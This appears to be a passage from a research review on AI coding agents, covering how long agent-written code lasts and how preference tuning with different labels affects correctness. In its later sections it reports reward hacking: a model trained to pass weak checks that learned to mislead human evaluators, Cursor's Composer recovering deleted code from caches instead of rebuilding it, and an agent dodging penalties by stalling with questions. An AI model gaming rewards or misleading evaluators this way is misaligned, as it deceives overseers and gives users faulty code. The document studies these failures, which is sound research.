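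Among verified fixes to agents' work, the agent that did the original work opened 69.6%, and people opened 27.4%. A person may have noticed the problem and asked the agent to fix it, so these figures don't show that agents found most of their own mistakes.

Fixes are more common than reverts, which are too rare to be useful for comparing models. Hua found that developers reverted only 17 of 5,878 merged pull requests within 30 days. The revert rate was 0.30% for both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

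### How long merged code lasts

Studies of how long agent-written code survives have reached conflicting conclusions, and Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tried to find out why in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. They tracked 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and repeated the analysis in 88 ways. They used the hazard ratio, which compares how likely agent-written and human-written lines are to change at any given moment. A ratio below 1 means the agent's lines tend to last longer.

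Within the same projects, GitHub Copilot's lines were about a third less likely to change than human lines (ratio 0.65, interval 0.46 to 0.95). Devin's ratio was 1.06, but its interval of 0.41 to 2.08 is too wide to show whether its code lasts longer than human code.

Rahman and colleagues ran 22 analyses comparing how soon Devin's code and human code changed across different projects. When they treated each line as independent evidence, Devin's lines changed sooner than human lines in 15 analyses. This was true in only 3 after they accounted for lines in the same project often changing together. The second approach is more reliable because a single commit can change hundreds of lines at once, and one commit restyled 128 of Devin's lines.

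That commit's message began with "fix:", so a simple keyword rule classified it as a defect repair. Rules like this made it seem that Devin's code changed for different reasons than human code. Labels from three language models showed no such difference, and they agreed with human labels about as well as two people's labels agreed with each other. After correction for the models' errors, about a quarter of the commits that changed earlier code repaired a defect, whether an agent or a person had written the earlier code.

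These results are consistent with the higher rate of follow-up fixes, because a pull request may need a one-line repair while its other lines last for months. The defect in that one line may matter more than the survival of the rest. The two studies also differ on who maintains agents' code, since Rahman and colleagues found that people make most of the later changes. Both findings can be right because most later changes are not fixes.

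## Training experiments on preference tuning and correctness

Researchers can also use developers' choices and test results to train models, and whatever these leave out then does more harm than it does in evaluation. Training that favours tidy but faulty code makes a model write more of it, while a leaderboard with the same bias puts some models in the wrong order. In experiments since 2024, preference tuning has raised pass rates in some cases and lowered them in others, depending largely on how the researchers decided which program in a pair was better.

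### How choices become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. People first judge a sample of a language model's answers, often by choosing between two. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This last step needs far more ratings than people could supply, so the reward model provides them instead. It tends to repeat the human raters' mistakes.

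Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce good answers without seeing any bad ones. DPO adjusts the model to minimise a quantity called the loss. In slightly simplified notation, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, give it as

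L = −average of log σ(β(r⁺ − r⁻))

r⁺ = log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x))

r⁻ = log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))

Here x is the request, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for a copy frozen before training. So r⁺ is positive if training has made the preferred answer more likely. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the one in the Bradley-Terry model, with βr⁺ and βr⁻ as the strengths of the two answers. The smaller the constant β, the further the model may move from the frozen copy.

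Before training, r⁺ and r⁻ are both 0, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, r⁺ − r⁻ is log 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.1, σ(0.139) is 0.53 and the loss falls to 0.63.

The loss depends only on the difference between r⁺ and r⁻, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops faster. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the only training pair prefers the first to the second. Probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 minimize the loss, although they make the preferred answer less likely and give most of the probability to the third answer, which nobody judged. If the first answer works and the third doesn't, the model writes working code less often after training, even though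 the label was right.

### When raters choose the faulty program

Wrong labels are a more obvious danger. Suppose a developer wants the average value of a list of orders, or `None` if the list is empty. Program A is correct but plain:

```python
def average_order(o):
    t = 0
    n = 0
    for v in o:
        t = t + v
        n = n + 1
    if n == 0:
        return None
    return t / n
```

Program B is tidier, but it crashes on an empty list:

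```python
def average_order(values):
    """Return the average order value."""
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

If raters notice the crash 30% of the time and otherwise choose the tidier code, B wins 70% of the votes. Over many such votes, the DPO loss is lowest when σ, the predicted probability that B wins, equals 0.7. With β = 1, a model that originally wrote the two programs equally often would then write B about 2.3 times as often as A. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the ratio is (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. A real model never fits one pair this exactly, but training can turn a modest majority of votes for B into a near certainty that the model will write B rather than A.

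The same raters would still teach the model something about correctness. If A and B were equally tidy, and raters who missed the crash chose at random, A would win 65% of the votes. Faulty code wins only if it looks better and raters miss the fault more than half the time. The developers in Liu and colleagues' study, who took several minutes over each pair, chose the failing program in 5.7% of correctness pairs. Votes cast within seconds are more likely to favor faulty code.

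### Four sources of labels

Four experiments used different signals to decide what counted as better code. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CodeDPO*, used tests. Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024), in *CodeUltraFeedback*, used a language model as a judge, and Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *ProSec*, used a security scanner. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used a reward designed to imitate human evaluators. The table compares one model from each experiment just before and just after this training, except that the speed gain covers several models:

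| Source of the signal | Preferred quality | Correct at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Code runs 1.25 to 1.45 times as fast | 73.2% to 83.5% |
| Model judge | Judge's rating rises from 6.51 to 7.36 out of 10 | 51.2% to 43.1% |
| Security scanner | Vulnerable share falls from 52.0% to 26.0% | 24.9% to 29.0% |
| Imitation of human evaluators | Evaluators' approval rises by 14.3 points | Almost unchanged |

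The models and problems differ between rows, so the sizes of the changes are not comparable.

### Tests as the labeller

Zhang and colleagues had no trusted tests for their training tasks. They had a larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, write 15 solutions and 15 tests for each task, and ran the solutions against the tests. Every solution and test started with a score of 1, which they updated ten times:

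new score of a solution = (1 − d) × old score + d × sum of the scores of the tests it passes

Each test's score changed in the same way, according to the solutions that passed it. With d = 0.5, a solution that passes three tests goes from 1 to 2 in the first round, while one that passes a single test stays at 1. (Zhang and colleagues used d = 0.85.) In later rounds, a test counts for more if high-scoring solutions pass it, which reduces the influence of faulty tests. On HumanEval, the final scores correlated at 0.86 with the solutions' actual correctness, compared with 0.77 for counting passed tests. The method could still fail if most of the solutions and some of the tests shared a mistake.

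The final data contained 93,000 pairs for correctness and 21,000 for speed. Training improved both qualities, but much of the gain in correctness may come from imitating good code rather than comparing it with bad code. A small model, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, rose from 31.5% to 42.1% on HumanEval with DPO, and to 39.0% when trained only to imitate the best solutions. Comparing solutions with rejected ones therefore added about 3 of the 10.5 points, or five of the 164 problems.

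When Zhang and colleagues chose the preferred and rejected solutions at random, the same model's score fell to 21.3%. Training on pairs whose labels are unrelated to correctness can therefore make a model's code less correct, even if nobody prefers faulty code. Part of the drop probably occurred because their version of the loss also trains the model to imitate whichever solution is labeled as preferred.

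Training on test labels doesn't guarantee a gain either. Zhang and colleagues also reproduced Code-Optimise, an earlier method that built its pairs from only 384 problems, and it lowered their strongest model's score from 73.2% to 68.9%. They left measuring readability and security for future work.

### A language model as the labeller

Weyssow and colleagues collected four answers to each of 10,000 coding requests from a pool of 14 models. GPT-3.5 rated the answers to each request on one of five qualities: instruction following, explanation, efficiency, readability or style. The highest-rated and lowest-rated answers formed a pair. The team then trained CodeLlama 7B on 9,500 pairs, with and without first fine-tuning it on about 96,000 answers by GPT-4:

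| Version | GPT-3.5's rating | GPT-4's rating | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.00 | 4.72 | 37.9% | 60.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 6.51 | 5.84 | 51.2% | 82.9% |
| DPO only | 7.15 | 5.08 | 42.3% | 80.5% |
| Fine-tuned, then DPO | 7.36 | 5.85 | 43.1% | 75.6% |

Weyssow and colleagues conclude that their training improves both coding preferences and correctness. Both did improve over the original model, but the gain in correctness came from the fine-tuning. Adding DPO to the fine-tuned model lowered pass@1 by 8.1 points, and GPT-4 rated the resulting code barely higher. Only GPT-3.5, which had labelled the training pairs, rated it clearly higher.

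The choice of judge probably contributed to the loss. When both judges rated solutions to HumanEval problems, GPT-4 gave higher ratings to those that passed the tests, while GPT-3.5 rated passing and failing solutions almost the same. GPT-3.5's labels may therefore have been about as informative about correctness as Zhang and colleagues' random pairs.

GPT-3.5's ratings still contained some information about readability. On a sample of 20 answers, they agreed better than GPT-4's did with ratings by two of the researchers, so the code may really have become easier to read. Overtraining could also explain part of the loss, because Weyssow and colleagues trained the model until it ranked every training pair correctly.

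### A security scanner as the labeller

Xu and colleagues needed pairs of vulnerable and safe programs, but only about 0.7% of ordinary coding tasks led a model to write code that their scanner flagged. So they had Claude 3.5 Haiku write tasks likely to provoke known types of flaw. The model being trained attempted these tasks and then repaired the code the scanner flagged. The researchers paired each repaired program with its vulnerable version and marked the repaired one as preferred.

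A model trained only on such pairs may add security measures where they do harm. For example, it might clean text as if for a web page in a program that only prints to the command line. Xu and colleagues added a second set of pairs from ordinary tasks that marked the ordinary program as better than the security-minded one. They trained mainly with SimPO, a method related to DPO that needs no frozen copy of the model and compares average probabilities per token, so length matters less.

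With both sets, security and correctness improved together. The table shows the results for CodeLlama 7B. For Phi-3 mini, the share of vulnerable programs fell from 50.6% to 33.5%, and pass@1 on a multilingual version of HumanEval rose from 32.4% to 34.2%.

The trade-off appeared when Xu and colleagues removed most of the ordinary pairs:

| Ordinary pairs kept | Vulnerable programs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
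| Before training | 40.8% | 42.8% |
| One tenth | 5.9% | 15.3% |
| Three tenths | 27.5% | 42.1% |
| Seven tenths | 25.6% | 45.1% |

The model with the fewest ordinary pairs looks by far the safest, but it solves about a third as many problems as it did before. The scanner also doesn't check whether a program works, so some of the model's code may be safe only because it does very little.

### A reward that imitates human evaluators

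Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The team therefore rewarded a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model for passing the two simplest of each problem's tests, which numbered 34 on average. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

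Ten students with Python experience then judged programs that the model wrote before and after training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run the code. Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the students accepted 29.6% of the programs from before training and 47.9% of those from after.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator tried, but afterwards wrong programs could pass all three to five tests. The reward did not encourage readable code, and these programs also had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, which made their faults harder to find by reading.

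The experiment had few evaluators, and the increase in their error rate only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). It isn't a direct test of developers' preferences, because the training used no human judgements and the evaluators had to say whether a program was correct, not whether they liked it. The experiment does show that a model can learn to pass the checks people usually make without getting better at the task.

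### Six preferences and two ways to train

Yin and colleagues compared fine-tuning and DPO more systematically. They used programming problems from APPS, the collection that Wen and colleagues had also used, and set aside 500 for testing. For the rest, they gathered solutions by people and by three models with 32 to 34 billion parameters, and built a separate set of pairs for each of six preferences. They then trained six smaller models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, in three ways. The percentages below are averages over the six models:

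| Preference | Preferred program | Original | Fine-tuning | DPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Scores highest on tests | 12.3% | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| Security | Has no injected flaw | 73.0% | 86.8% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Code smells | Has no smells | 81.4% | 93.4% | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Efficiency | Uses fewest processor instructions | 69.9% | 83.6% | 77.3% | 86.2% |
| Complexity | Has lowest cyclomatic complexity | 29.1% | 97.8% | 55.6% | 98.1% |
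| Conciseness | Is shortest | 47.3% | 92.6% | 52.1% | 96.0% |

The correctness row gives pass@5, and the security row gives the share of secure answers on a separate benchmark. The other rows give the share of passing solutions that had the desired quality.

Yin and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They argue that fine-tuning is enough when a checker can confirm that a program is as good as it can be, as with correctness, security and code smells. For the other three preferences, a better program than the preferred one may exist, and DPO after fine-tuning can help the model find it. DPO alone did worse than fine-tuning alone in every row, likely in part because fine-tuning lets a small model imitate the work of people and much larger models.

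In the correctness experiment, adding DPO to fine-tuning lowered pass@5 for five of the six models and left the sixth unchanged. The losses were small. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, for example, fell from 27.0% to 25.8%, a difference of six problems out of 500. With DPO alone, only DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B fell below its original score, from 8.6% to 8.0%.

For the other preferences, Yin and colleagues do not report pass@5 separately. They do give the estimated share of problems for which at least one of five solutions passes the tests and also has the desired quality:

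| Preference | Original | Fine-tuning | DPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 10.8% | 14.5% | 11.5% | 13.6% |
| Efficiency | 10.5% | 12.8% | 10.9% | 12.5% |
| Complexity | 4.8% | 15.1% | 9.3% | 14.1% |
| Conciseness | 8.0% | 11.6% | 9.1% | 12.0% |

By this measure, the combination has a clear average lead only for conciseness. For efficiency, it did better on four of the six models, but one large loss lowered its average. The complexity row approximates the missing pass@5 rates, because nearly all passing solutions were simple after fine-tuning. Adding DPO therefore lowered correctness by about one percentage point, much as it did in the correctness experiment. Yin and colleagues also suggest that DPO may lower the pass rate.

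They also propose a method that uses both losses at once:

L = α × L_DPO + (1 − α) × L_SFT

L_SFT is the loss for fine-tuning, and α is the average probability that the model gives to each token of an answer. Training therefore starts close to fine-tuning and shifts towards DPO as the model becomes more confident. Yin and colleagues describe the results as comparable or superior to those of the older methods. But on code smells, the new method raised the average share of clean code among passing solutions from 93.4% to 96.4% while lowering the share of problems with a clean, working solution from 14.5% to 12.4%, and this second share fell for all six models.

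### Products trained on what developers accept

Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it on users' reactions. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

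0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make no suggestion when p is below 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Under this scheme, a faulty suggestion that 60% of programmers would accept earns an average reward of 0.35. A correct but odd-looking one that only 20% would accept earns −0.05, so the model learns to withhold it.

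The new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. With the same number of opportunities, users would accept almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but see fewer unwanted ones. Jackson and colleagues publish no measure of correctness.

GitHub originally optimised Copilot's completions for acceptance rate, but found that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the accepted characters that stay in the code. For its newer model, it reports 20% more retained characters, a 12% higher acceptance rate and 35% lower latency. An early version of its reinforcement learning favoured longer completions, which led the model to add too many comments, so GitHub began to penalise unnecessary ones.

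GitHub publishes some evidence on correctness, a comparison in which its model beats a small general-purpose model from OpenAI on gap-filling problems. It also runs build-and-test checks during development, but it does not publish pass rates for the new model and its predecessor. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether correctness rose or fell when acceptance increased.

Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on signals from live use. According to daily.dev's summary, the agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Neither figure measures correctness directly, though code that persists is less likely to have an obvious fault. Cursor found that the agent had learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The company changed the reward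 before the agent stopped editing almost entirely.

### Training on tests alone

Fatigue and tidy code don't affect test results, but a model trained on tests learns to do whatever passes them. Wen and colleagues' experiment is also an example, since their reward consisted of two easy tests. When they rewarded a model only for passing all of a problem's tests, correctness did improve, and the evaluators' acceptance of wrong programs rose much less. Most of the trouble therefore seems to have come from the weak two-test reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

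Even with stronger tests, a model can find shortcuts. For Composer 2.5, Cursor created training tasks by having an agent delete a feature from a working project. The model had to rebuild the feature, and its reward depended on passing the project's tests. As the model became more capable, it found ways to recover the deleted work instead of rebuilding it. It once reconstructed a missing function signature from a leftover type-checking cache, and another time it decompiled Java files to work out how an external library worked. Cursor's monitoring caught both cases. The resulting code may have been correct, but the reward no longer measured the skill the task was meant to teach.

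Tests also give the same reward to passing code whether or not it is readable. Cursor's reward for Composer 2, released in 2026, therefore combines correctness with succinctness and adherence to software engineering principles.

The effect of such a reward depends on how it combines its parts. Suppose a plain program passes the tests and scores 0.4 for quality, while a tidy one fails and scores 0.9. If the reward is 1 for passing plus w times the quality score, the failing program gets the higher reward whenever w is above 2. Multiplying the two parts avoids this, because a failing program then always gets a reward of 0.

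Multiplication helps only if the tests detect the fault. If no test runs `average_order` on an empty list, both versions pass, and the one that crashes gets the higher reward because of its quality score. A combined reward needs stronger tests than a reward for correctness alone, because it also rewards tidiness in code with faults that the tests miss.

### When correctness suffers and what remains untested

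These experiments suggest that correctness and a preferred quality improve together when the labels reflect correctness, or when training includes enough ordinary examples to preserve correctness. Xu and colleagues' model lost most of its ability when those examples were scarce, and Weyssow and colleagues' judge barely distinguished working code from broken code. Even with accurate labels, DPO can reduce correctness because it can make good answers less likely. But Yin and colleagues found that adding DPO caused a loss of only about one point, which was smaller than the gain from the earlier fine-tuning.

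The choice of baseline matters as much as the labels. Weyssow and colleagues' final model is better at writing correct code than the original model but worse than the fine-tuned version. A company that reports only the comparison with the original could hide a loss caused by preference tuning. This loss differs from the one Zhong and colleagues measured when they added instructions to a prompt, because it can affect requests that mention no preference.

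Neither the four labelling experiments nor Yin and colleagues' study trained a model on developers' own choices between programs and then measured its pass rate. Cursor trains on such choices but publishes only users' reactions. The main experiments used models from 2024 or earlier with at most about 7 billion parameters. Today's much larger models may lose less correctness or exploit a weak reward more effectively.

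Researchers could test this directly by taking a large set of votes on pairs of programs and running both programs in each pair against strong tests. They would then train one copy of a model after removing pairs at random, and another after removing every pair in which a failing program beat a working one. Both copies would lose the same number of pairs, to keep the amount of training equal. The difference in pass rates would show how much the mistaken votes reduced correctness, and a blind comparison by developers would show whether the second model was less popular.
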